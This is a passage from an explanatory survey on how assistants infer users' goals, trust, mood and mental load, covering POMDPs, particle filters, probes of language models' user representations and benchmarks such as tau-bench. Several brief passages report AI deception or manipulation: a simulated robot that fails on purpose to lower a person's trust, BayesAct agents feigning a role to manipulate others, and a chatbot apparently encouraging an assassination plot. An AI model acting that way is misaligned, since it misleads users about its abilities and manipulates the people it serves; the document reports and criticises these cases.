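An actor washed their hands in both tests, and no one with dementia took part. The University of Waterloo's *ACT@HOME* page identifies the actor as the student who built the system. In the first test, the actor made wider and quicker movements, and the prototype estimated a more powerful role for them and gave less forceful prompts. But the researchers had also started that test with an estimate of a more powerful role, so the movements may explain only part of the difference.

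More recently, Lithoxoidou, Eleftherakis and colleagues (2025) combined affect control theory with ChatGPT in *Advancing Affective Intelligence in Virtual Agents Using Affect Control Theory*. They leave open whether the combination makes users more satisfied in longer conversations.

### Trust

Trust matters because it affects whether people accept help. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, a person can let it continue or step in and take the object themselves. Both share these rewards:

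| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| robot drops the object | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's model represents trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7. Trust affects p, the probability of success that the person expects from the robot. The person lets the robot continue with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[p · r_success + (1 − p) · r_failure]))

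For the glass, the expression in square brackets is 12p − 9. A person who expects success with probability 0.6 lets the robot continue with probability 0.14, compared with 0.86 for a person who expects it with probability 0.9. For a bottle, the same two people let it continue with probabilities 0.65 and 0.71. The robot can therefore infer more about a person's trust by reaching for the glass, although reaching for a bottle is a safer way to build that trust.

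Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and reported their trust after each step. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with larger drops when trust was high. The model predicted people's choices slightly better than a model without trust, but it had more adjustable parameters.

In the main experiment, the robot had to estimate trust without seeing people's questionnaire answers. It moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. A second version ignored trust and started with the glass, which had the highest reward. In an online test with 201 people, participants using the trust-aware version stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a laboratory test with 20 people, the reductions were 100% and 71%.

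The robot never dropped anything in these tests. A robot that always moved the bottles first might have done just as well without estimating trust, but the experiment didn't test that.

The model can also lead a robot to reduce the person's trust in it. In simulations where the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, it reached for the can first to see whether the person stepped in. If they didn't, it dropped the bottles on purpose, so that the person would be more likely to take over when it reached for the glass. The average reward for this strategy was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. Chen and colleagues' robot couldn't speak, but an office assistant can warn the user that it often makes mistakes with a task, whereas failing on purpose would mislead the user about what it can do.

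*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar model to a robot supervised by a person. Trust changes with how well the robot handles each incident and whether the person takes over.

Trust also affects how an assistant should interpret a correction. In the earlier case, the office assistant opens last year's report with a belief of 0.987 that the user wants it, and the user closes it immediately. Suppose one in five users distrusts the assistant and closes the right document half of the time, while other users close it only 2% of the time. Users who want a new report still close last year's report 90% of the time, whether or not they trust the assistant.

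The probability that the user wants last year's report falls to 0.91, and the probability that they distrust the assistant rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The assistant probably found the right file but shouldn't open it again. It could show the user where the file is and let them open it.

### Mental load

Mental load is the effort of taking in and remembering what a task requires. In *Balancing the Mental Load*, a 2026 workshop paper, Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel tested an AI agent that adapts to the user's mental load. The 120 participants played twelve rounds of an online bomb-disposal game. In each round, the agent gave them a sequence of wires to remember while they solved a puzzle. From the seventh round on, a timer, a possible bonus and harsher feedback put them under pressure.

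The agent used a POMDP whose hidden state was the number of wires the person could remember, from 3 to 10. It chose how many wires to give and observed only whether the person remembered them correctly. The reward was 100 for matching the person's capacity, −50 for too many wires and −10 for too few. When the agent had narrowed the capacity to six or seven, giving seven wires had the higher expected immediate reward only if the probability of seven was above 0.58. In the model, capacity tends to rise with practice, drop under pressure and decline with fatigue.

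The paper compares this agent with a simple rule that adds a wire after each correct answer and removes one after two wrong answers in a row. People working with the POMDP agent gave significantly more correct answers, although the average number of wires was not significantly different. They rated 282 of 480 rounds as difficult, compared with 319 under the simple rule. A third agent, which used a POMDP fitted to data from the first two groups, didn't improve accuracy further. The table gives the probability of a correct answer, calculated from the paper's regression results.

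| Agent | Round 1 | Round 6 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple rule | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| POMDP based on theory | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| POMDP fitted to data | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The comparison favours the POMDP agents because the simple rule keeps adding wires until people fail. Its increases and decreases balance only when people are right about a third of the time. The rule is therefore useful for finding the limits of someone's memory, but not for preventing mistakes. The researchers also didn't check the agents' estimates against a separate memory test, so the agents may have helped without accurately estimating anyone's memory capacity.

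An office assistant could use a similar estimate to decide how many files to list at once. It would have less evidence, though, because it usually can't tell whether a user has remembered something correctly.

### Whether to model emotion at all

Supporters argue that assistants help better if they understand how people feel. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving assistants a "mental world model" of the user. It mentions Woebot and Wysa, chatbots that offer emotional support and cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers work at Meta, which has a commercial interest in such models because it sells smart glasses with a built-in assistant.

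Safety is another reason to infer a user's state of mind. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) cites the case of a person sentenced to nine years for attempting to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that appeared to encourage the plan. The case is a strong reason for an assistant to pay attention to what users intend to do, but a weaker reason to detect their everyday moods.

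A major objection is that outward signs are unreliable evidence of emotion. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions in 2019 and found that people scowl when angry or smile when happy more often than chance. But people's expressions of the same emotion vary between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can go with different emotions.

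Suppose the office assistant has a camera. Frustrated users frown 30% of the time, and calm users frown in concentration 10% of the time. If the probability of frustration starts at 0.50, a frown raises it to 0.75, so the assistant opens the report. Without a frown, the probability falls to 0.44, and the assistant asks. The average value is 5.2 with the camera, 5 without it, and 6.5 if the assistant knew the user's mood.

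If the probability of frustration starts at 0.20, a frown raises it only to 0.43. The assistant asks whether or not the user frowns, so the camera adds no value. An assistant that treated every frown as proof of frustration would open the report instead, which is worth about 1.6 less than asking.

These small benefits require a camera that watches people while they work. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of private information from such signals among the ethical risks. It also warns about biased models and people relying too much on assistants that seem human.

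An assistant could also use a model of the user's feelings to manipulate them. Asghar and Hoey let BayesAct agents plan ahead instead of only following social norms, and this planning led to manipulation in simulated games. An agent could, for example, pretend to have a different role so that others respond in a way that benefits it.

Brännström and Nieves propose a safeguard in which the designer specifies which emotional changes the assistant must not cause, and a program finds sequences of actions that comply. The designer models emotions using factors such as whether an event fits the user's goals, who is responsible for it and how much control the user has. The safeguard can rule out forbidden changes in the model, but a real user may react differently.

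An assistant can often avoid these problems by estimating the effect of a feeling instead of the feeling. The office assistant mainly needs to know how much a question would bother the user now. It can estimate this from whether the user answered or dismissed its last few questions, without deciding whether they are frustrated or just busy. The cause sometimes matters, since a busy user may welcome the question an hour later, while a user in distress may need help from another person.

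### Legal limits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under European Commission guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for the safety exception. The Act does not count physical states such as pain and tiredness as emotions.

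An office assistant therefore may not infer frustration from a webcam or from how someone types. The ban does not stop it from using the words of a complaint or the fact that a user has dismissed three questions. The GRE tutor relied on remarks that students clicked on, which the ban also does not cover. A school could not use a version of the tutor that inferred emotions from students' faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

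Where the Act allows emotion recognition from biometric data, it classifies these systems as high-risk, which brings extra obligations. Amendments in July 2026 delayed these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education stayed in force.

Similar limits may follow elsewhere. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, October 2026) reports plans for a statewide ban that would also cover collecting neural data.

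## Whether to write the belief out or leave it to a trained network

When an assistant tracks a user's goals, knowledge and mood together, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With ten goals, three moods and twenty facts the user may or may not know, there are 10 × 3 × 2²⁰ combinations, or about 31 million. Exact filtering, the method in most of the examples so far, stores a probability for each combination and updates them all after every click. When there are too many combinations for this, the designer can work with a sample of them or train a neural network to remember what is useful.

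### Representing a belief with samples

A particle filter replaces the list with a sample of imagined users, called particles, each with a definite goal, knowledge and mood. Suppose the office assistant starts with 1,000 particles, of which 600 want the old report and 400 want a new one. When the real user opens "Reports", the assistant simulates one action for every particle and keeps only those that also open "Reports". About 480 of the first group and 120 of the second remain, so the estimated probability that the user wants the old report is 480/600 = 0.80, as in the exact calculation.

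The accuracy of this estimate depends mainly on the number of particles, so the method still works when there are 31 million combinations. But unlikely possibilities can disappear from the sample. After four such actions, about 246 particles represent a user who wants the old report and only three represent a user who wants a new one, and there is a 4% chance that no particles of the second kind are left. If the assistant then opened last year's report and the user closed it immediately, an exact belief that the user wants the old report would fall from 0.987 to 0.63. A filter with no particles left for a new report would stay at 1. Designers can reduce this risk by making small random changes to the particles, as BayesAct does with its estimates of the user's role.

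POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which Silver and Veness published in 2010, combines a particle filter with a search through possible futures:

1. It draws one particle, such as a user who wants the old report and missed the hint.
2. It tries out a series of assistant actions on this simulated user, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
3. It adds the resulting reward to the averages for that series of actions and observations.
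4. After many simulations, it takes the action with the highest average. When the real user responds, it keeps the particles that responded in the same way.

The simulated assistant chooses its actions using only what it would have observed, not the particle's goal, so POMCP doesn't overestimate the value of waiting the way QMDP does. The designer has to supply a simulator of the user, but not a formula for the probability of each user action. The main drawback is the computation it needs before every move. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) describes POMCP and related methods as powerful but heavyweight.

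### The arguments for each approach

A belief made of explicit probabilities or particles is easy to inspect and correct. The designer can see that the assistant gives the old report a probability of 0.80, and can check whether such probabilities are accurate. If the company deletes the archive, the designer can change the user model the same day, whereas a trained network may need new examples. The same belief also works with different rewards, so if the penalty for asking a question rises, the assistant only has to recalculate which action is best.

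The alternative is end-to-end training, in which a network learns to choose high-reward actions directly from the history. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory, and nobody decides what those numbers should stand for. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can use earlier inputs directly. Since a belief is calculated from the history, a large enough network could in principle learn any policy based on a belief. It may do better than a hand-made belief, because it isn't limited to the goals the designer listed. If trained on many users, it might learn to help someone who wants the report from two years ago.

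In practice, training may not find such a policy. Remembering the first click brings no reward until the network has learned to use it, and the network can't learn to use a click it forgets. In the Minecraft game, AssistanceZero, which also learned to predict the goal, did far better than PPO with memory. A network's memory is also hard to check. A designer who leaves mood out of an explicit model knows that the assistant doesn't estimate it, but a trained network may learn to estimate it unasked.

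### Training a network to output probabilities

A network can also produce an explicit belief. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained language models, some of which also accept images, to read a person's actions and list several hypotheses about their goal, each with a probability. The training data didn't include the true goals. Instead, each answer earned the reward

R = Σ q(m) [log P(actions | m) + log P(m)] − Σ q(m) log q(m)

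Here q(m) is the probability that the network assigns to hypothesis m. The first sum is high when the network assigns high probability to hypotheses that are plausible in advance and make the person's actions likely. The second part is the entropy of q, which is higher when the network spreads its probability over several hypotheses.

For a given list of hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the answer with the highest reward. In the office example, the prior times the likelihood after one click is 0.48 for the old report and 0.12 for a new one. The table shows the reward, computed with natural logarithms, for three possible answers.

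| Probability of old report, new report | Reward | Reward without entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.73 | −1.43 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | −0.51 | −1.01 |
| 1, 0 | −0.73 | −0.73 |

With the entropy term, the correct belief scores best. Without it, the network does best by claiming to be certain.

The test took place in a simulated household, where a helper fetches objects for a person whose goal it has to infer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, sped up the person's work by 19.1% after training, compared with 2.3% before. The speedup was only 5.2% when training left out the entropy term, and 10.3% when it allowed only one hypothesis at a time. This is good evidence that keeping several possibilities open helps, since everything else about the training stayed the same.

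Larger models without special training did worse or about as well. In the household, GPT-5.2 produced a speedup of 9.4% and Gemini-3-Flash 17.7%. In a simpler grid world, neither produced any speedup, because their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning around. Both models had to answer without extended reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them.

Twelve people then did four household tasks in the simulator. MindZero sped them up by 19.7%, the untrained small model by 2.6% and Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real one.

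Training without labelled goals still requires a user model, because a planner or another language model has to estimate how likely the person's actions are under each hypothesis. The network learns any errors in that estimate. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare MindZero with a helper trained end to end, so their study supports learning a belief but can't show that an explicit one is necessary.

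### Adding predictions to a learned memory

Haile tested a smaller addition to a learned memory, using the card game Skyjo, in which most cards start face down. Haile's program, SkyNet, builds on MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to search for good moves. MuZero summarises the situation as a list of numbers, and the designer does not assign any of them to the hidden cards. SkyNet adds predictions of who will win and how the players will rank, and it also tells the network which player's perspective to use when evaluating the game. SkyNet does not calculate probabilities for the hidden cards.

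The two programs played 1,000 games against each other at each of five stages of training.

| Training rounds | Games won by SkyNet |
|---|---|
| 125 | 36.0% |
| 250 | 42.2% |
| 500 | 66.8% |
| 750 | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% |

Haile suggests that the extra predictions compete with the main task while data is scarce and help later. A designer who stopped after 250 rounds would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The comparison doesn't show which addition helped most, because no version was trained with only one of them. Turning off the perspective information in the finished network made it much weaker, but a network that has learned to rely on an input usually performs worse without it.

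Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, isolate more directly what a belief contributes. In their cooking game, two agents prepare burritos together, and each sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it. Their system, PIP, has one recurrent network for choosing actions and a second for beliefs about the partner. The second network predicts the partner's current and future positions and its likely actions, both soon and later on. It doesn't infer the partner's goal, despite the system's name. PIP passes this network's internal state, along with a measure of its uncertainty about the partner's location, to the network that chooses actions.

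PIP also practises with a more varied set of simulated partners than GAMMA, an earlier method that uses a single recurrent network. The researchers tested the two changes separately and together in an open kitchen with 12 unfamiliar partners. The table gives average rewards and standard errors.

| Practice partners | No belief network | With belief network |
|---|---|---|
| as in GAMMA | 163.3 ± 10.6 | 183.1 ± 12.3 |
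| more varied | 181.6 ± 9.1 | 249.0 ± 12.2 |

The belief network added 67 points when the practice partners were varied and 20 when they were not, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. An agent that has practiced with few kinds of partner may have little use for more information about them.

To test whether the gain came simply from a larger network, the researchers enlarged GAMMA's memory until it was about the size of PIP. Its score fell to 145.8. Adding predictions of the partner's position and action to GAMMA's own network lowered the score to 88.7, perhaps because the same memory had to serve both the predictions and the choice of actions. Both versions kept GAMMA's practice partners, so their scores should be compared with 183.1 rather than with PIP's full score of 249.0. The added predictions also differed somewhat from PIP's, but the results still suggest that it matters where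 a designer puts the predictions.

Yang and colleagues blanked the signal from the belief network to check whether the finished system used its beliefs. This changed PIP's actions most when the partner had recently gone out of view, and reduced its reward most with partners that were often out of view.

In one study, 66 people each played for two minutes with PIP, two with GAMMA and two with a third method, GOAT. They scored 476 on average with PIP, 356 with GAMMA and 370 with GOAT, and 48 of them liked PIP best. The study shows that PIP works with real people, but it can't separate the effect of the belief network from that of the practice partners. Training the belief network required the partner's true positions and actions, which may be hard to obtain outside a simulator.

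### Beliefs inside transformers

Networks may form beliefs even when nobody trains them to. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a source with a few hidden states. They knew the source's rules, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct belief about its state after any sequence. They looked for this belief in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the sequence.

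For a source with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear formula recovered nearly the same pattern from the network's activations. Randomly reassigning the beliefs to different sequences made the pattern disappear, so the pattern wasn't just an artifact of the formula.

With a second source of symbols, different beliefs sometimes led to the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently, although the difference was visible only in the combined activations of all its layers. It had retained information about symbols further ahead, and an assistant needs the same kind of information when a click becomes important only several steps later.

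A transformer processes earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't update a belief in quite the usual way. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention, the mechanism that gathers information from earlier symbols, starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each symbol. In the office example, the first click raises the belief from 0.60 to 0.80, a correction of 0.20. Adding another 0.20 for a second click gives 1.00, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.914. Adding it again for a third click would give 1.20, which is impossible for a probability. In the transformers studied, the layer after attention reshaped such sums into something close to the correct belief.

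Transformers also tend to keep separate beliefs about separate facts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on sources with five hidden parts. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only ten. When the parts were independent, the networks settled on about ten dimensions, which loses no information. When the parts depended on one another, the networks still began with separate beliefs and only gradually added dimensions, even though this made their early predictions worse.

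Treating the user's goal and knowledge as independent could mislead the office assistant in the example where the template has moved. After one action in "Reports", the user wants the old report with probability 0.80 and doesn't know about the move with probability 0.35. If these were independent, the probability that the user wants a new report and doesn't know about the move would be 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, but the correct figure is 0.15. After a second action in "Reports", the assistant would assign a probability of 0.89 to the user wanting the old report, instead of 0.82.

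All of these experiments used artificial symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write text while secretly pushing it in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and from time to time the push switched to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear formula applied to the transformer's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made.

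But a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached about 52% on the same test. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction in the recent words. Unlike simple recognition, belief tracking also uses learned information about which direction can follow which, and this accounted for only a small part of the success.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models trained on ordinary text represent beliefs about streams of numbers as curved surfaces in their activations. Changing such a belief without side effects requires moving the activations along the surface. The analysis covers only numerical tasks, so it leaves open whether beliefs about a user have a similar structure.

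### What language models represent about their users

Many studies look for a model's picture of its user with a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from the model's activations. In 2024, Yida Chen and others reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chat model Llama 2 with 94–98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a basic classifier could predict the same facts with 92–98% accuracy from the text of the conversations alone. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these facts, so the probes' success neither proves nor rules out that the model forms a picture of the user.

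Garg recommends comparing every probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the same thing, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input. A low score can also mislead. A probe of SkyNet explained only 17% of the variation in the total of the opponent's hidden cards, but the visible cards may not allow a much better prediction.

Even a probe that scores above the floor shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, including their education, income and emotional state. They then compressed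 the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the copy gave the same answers as the original.

Changing the 128 numbers then changed the model's beliefs about the user. In Llama 3.1, it flipped 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for the same kind of change to the full activations and 13% for a random change. It also changed what the model wrote. For example, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to suggest cheaper travel. But the edits weren't precise, since they also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes. The method also doesn't measure whether the model's beliefs about the user are true.

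Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial users do poorly on real conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, probes trained on prompts that openly described the user scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations.

Asking a model what it thinks of its user may not be enough either. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a decoder that read the model's activations did better than direct questions, and it predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes. The researchers warn that these hidden beliefs can do harm, for instance if a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces their fears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the neurons that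 contribute to one such inference, that a user interested in weightlifting is male.

Models may also fail to use what a conversation reveals about the user's present situation. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, collected 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users in different contexts. About 74% of the variation was between contexts for the same person, and 26% was between people. Yet the language models they tested gave similar responses whatever state the user was in. The models may have missed the differences, or detected them without acting on them.

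Writing the belief out is safer for the office assistant. Its list of possible user goals is short, and a language model can still estimate how likely a typed sentence is under each goal. A separate calculation can then turn the resulting belief into an action, so the designer knows that the belief affects what the assistant does. A designer who relies instead on a language model's internal picture of the user can test whether it has this effect by changing the inferred goal in the activations, without changing the conversation, and checking whether the assistant opens a different document.

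## When to act, ask, inform or wait

The assistant uses its belief to score each option as in the belief MDP, adding the expected immediate result to what it can expect to achieve afterwards. Asking a question scores well only if the answer leads to better choices later, because the score includes no separate bonus for gaining information.

In practice, the assistant works through a small tree of possible futures:

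1. It lists its options, including doing nothing.
2. For each option, it uses the user model to predict what the user might do next, and how likely each response is.
3. It works out the belief it would have after each response.
4. It scores the best option from each of these beliefs in the same way, down to a fixed depth.
5. It averages these scores and adds the immediate result.

It then takes the option with the highest score and repeats the calculation after the user's next action.

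Suppose the office user is busy, so a question costs 4 instead of 1. The assistant believes with probability 0.80 that the user wants last year's report. Opening it is worth 4, and asking is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The assistant can also watch the user's next action, at a cost of 0.5 for the delay. With probability 0.70 that action favours the old report and raises the belief to 0.914, where opening the report is worth 7.43. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.533, and asking is the best option left. Waiting is therefore worth

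0.70 × 7.43 + 0.30 × 6 − 0.5 = 6.5

| What the assistant takes into account | Open last year's report | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the immediate result | 4 | −4 | −0.5 |
| what it can do after an answer or one more user action | 4 | 6 | 6.5 |
| up to two more user actions | 4 | 6 | 6.73 |
| up to four more user actions | 4 | 6 | 6.82 |

An assistant that counts only immediate results opens the report at once, because it sees only the downside of asking or waiting. An assistant that looks two user actions ahead waits for the first action. If that action points to a new report, the assistant asks. If it points to the old one, the assistant waits for a second action, then opens the report or asks. With this plan, the assistant interrupts the user 47% of the time and opens the wrong document about 2% of the time. Looking further ahead improves the results little here.

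Looking one step ahead is often good enough. If the assistant will observe the same user actions whatever it does, no option reveals more than the others. Mistakes may also do little harm, as with the suggestions that Fern and colleagues studied, which carried no penalty. And if the belief is already near 0 or 1, the assistant has little left to learn. Looking only one step ahead does the most harm when the assistant has to give up reward to get information and a wrong action is hard to undo.

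### Informing and offering

Telling the user something can help them and reveal their goal at the same time. Suppose the same user has stopped clicking, so waiting reveals nothing. The assistant can display a message that old reports are in the archive, at a cost of 0.5. Three quarters of users notice it, and those who want the old report open it themselves. This is worth 8 to them instead of 10, because they have to do the last step. If the user doesn't open the archive, the belief in the old report falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and the assistant asks. The message is then worth

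0.60 × 8 + 0.40 × 6 − 0.5 = 6.7

This is better than asking straight away (6) or opening the report (4).

How sure the assistant must be before it helps without being asked also depends on the form of the help. If leaving the user alone is worth 0, opening last year's report is better than doing nothing only when the assistant's belief that the user wants it is above 2/3. Suppose the assistant instead shows a link at the edge of the screen. The right link is worth 8, and a wrong one is worth −0.5 because it distracts the user. Showing the link is then better than doing nothing whenever the belief is above 0.5/8.5, or about 0.06.

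That low threshold is right only if users keep reading the links. At a belief of 0.06, about sixteen out of seventeen links are wrong, and most people would soon ignore them all. The designer therefore has to include the user's attention in the state, or set a higher threshold than the one calculated for a single link.

### A sidekick that plans to find out

A similar problem arises in video games when a computer-controlled partner has to support a human player. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez) describes a sidekick that plans over beliefs about the player's intentions. It can choose actions that reveal what the player is trying to do, or actions that will be useful whatever the player is trying to do.

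*Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (Macindoe, 2013) gives an example of how hard game developers find it to program a partner for the player. In the multiplayer version of *Lara Croft and the Guardian of Light*, two players use spears and ropes to help each other through puzzles. For the single-player version, the developers removed the second character and redesigned the game instead of programming a partner.

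One of Macindoe's test games is a chase through a maze with one-way doors. To see why beliefs matter there, suppose the player is chasing one of two robbers, each behind a different door, and the sidekick thinks either is equally likely to be the target. The right door leads to a catch in 10 moves and the wrong one in 30, so guessing takes 20 on average. A longer route takes 14 moves in total and passes a junction from which the sidekick can reach either robber. By the time the sidekick gets to the junction, the player's movements have shown which robber they are chasing.

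A planner that assumes the most likely robber is the target never takes the longer route, because there is a faster one for each robber. If it used its whole belief instead, it would take the longer route unless one robber had a probability above 0.80.

Macindoe's belief-space planner uses POMCP, the method from the previous section that combines a particle filter with a search. On two large maps, the time per decision grew in proportion to the number of futures the planner simulated, but the average score grew only with the logarithm of that number and then levelled off. Each doubling of the computing time therefore raised the score by about the same amount, until more time made no difference. The players in these tests were simulated, so the results can't show how well the sidekick would infer a real player's intentions.

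### Moving a cursor to learn the target

Some assistants choose the action that should reduce their uncertainty most, without calculating what the information is worth. BIGPoint, one of Gori and colleagues' two worked examples, does this to help a user move a cursor to a target. The user presses left or right, and the assistant decides how far the cursor moves. The assistant is given the positions of all the possible targets but isn't told which one the user wants.

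Uncertainty is measured by the entropy H of the belief. For each possible cursor position x, BIGPoint calculates the expected reduction

gain(x) = H(b) − Σ P(u | x) H(b_u)

where u is the user's next press and b_u is the belief after it. The user model assumes that people press towards their target but make a mistake with probability ε.

Suppose eight targets in a row are equally likely and ε = 0.1. The entropy is 3 bits. If the cursor moves to the middle, the user is equally likely to press left or right next. After a press to the right, each of the four targets on the right has a probability of 0.225, and each on the left has 0.025. The entropy is then 2.47 bits, and by symmetry the same after a press to the left, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

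If the cursor moves to the gap between the first and second targets instead, the user will press right with probability 0.80. Because that press is easy to predict, the expected information gain is only 0.25 bits. BIGPoint therefore chooses the middle.

If the user then presses right, BIGPoint moves the cursor past two more targets, because that splits the remaining probability most evenly. If the user never made mistakes, three presses would identify one of eight targets, whereas moving past one target per press could take seven or more.

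The aim in this example is to minimise presses, and reducing uncertainty is a reasonable substitute for that. It works poorly when some information doesn't matter. An office assistant following the same rule might ask a question at a belief of 0.987 because the answer would still remove a little uncertainty, even though opening the report is worth more.

The rule also doesn't account for what users are used to. Gori and colleagues point out that most operating systems use a fixed relation between hand and cursor movement, which people learn quickly. A cursor that jumps to wherever a press would be most informative is harder to predict. Their example uses a simulated user, so it doesn't show how people would react to such a cursor.

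### Whether language models ask

Most language-model assistants don't calculate such scores explicitly. Training determines how often they ask, and developers often train them on ratings of single replies. These ratings have the same flaw as counting only immediate results. A question delays the answer, so a complete reply based on a guess can earn a higher rating than a question. This may be one reason language models often write code without asking for the clarification they need.

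*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the expected result of the whole conversation instead. The method simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and scores the outcome. A question can then earn a high reward because of what the assistant does with the answer. On average, this training improved task performance by 18.5% over the methods it was compared with. In a study with 201 people, it raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. These results don't isolate how much of the benefit came from asking questions.

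Developers also use simulated users to train assistants that operate software. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, applies reinforcement learning to conversations in which the agent talks to a user and uses tools. The simulated user's behavior affects what the assistant learns about asking questions. If the user reveals everything in the first message, the assistant has no reason to learn to ask.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) shows that simulated users often give information before the assistant asks for it, even when instructed to wait. Seven language models played the user in 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. One simulated user opened a call about a phone fault by giving a name and number that nobody had requested.

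The user's most common mistake was giving information too early, with 480 cases. When this happened, the assistant's success rate was only 4.3 percentage points lower on average, but in successful conversations it made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. An assistant trained with such users would therefore earn the same reward for gathering less information. Jain and Sandhu didn't train one, so we don't know how much its questioning would suffer.

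### τ²-bench and its successors

τ²-bench, the phone-support test introduced earlier as an example of a Dec-POMDP, measures whether an assistant can get a user to do things that it can't do itself. Barres and colleagues built its tasks from small faults, such as airplane mode being on, which a program can combine and check automatically. This produced 2,285 phone-support tasks, of which they used 114.

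In the original tests in 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of shopping tasks and 56% of airline tasks, where only the assistant has tools. It completed 34% of the phone-support tasks, compared with 42% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To find out why, Barres and colleagues gave the assistant all the tools, including the user's. Having to guide a user instead lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of guiding a user, because the assistant working alone also received a written summary of the problem. Long tasks were hard in both versions, and with a user, success fell almost to zero when a task needed more than seven actions.

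Those scores are now out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on the phone-support tasks, compared with 98.7% for GPT-5.2 and 98.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the test in its overall index with a harder one from the same family.

τ³-bench, by Barres and colleagues, includes a harder test and corrects errors in the older tasks. In the harder test, a bank's assistant has to find the right rules among 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when given the necessary documents. The top score has since risen to 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced this test too, with one that measures work across business software, so its index no longer includes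 any test from the τ-bench family.

The banking test mainly adds the difficulty of finding and applying complicated rules, so its low scores are not evidence that models have become worse at helping users. The near-perfect phone scores show that current models can guide a simulated user who usually cooperates.

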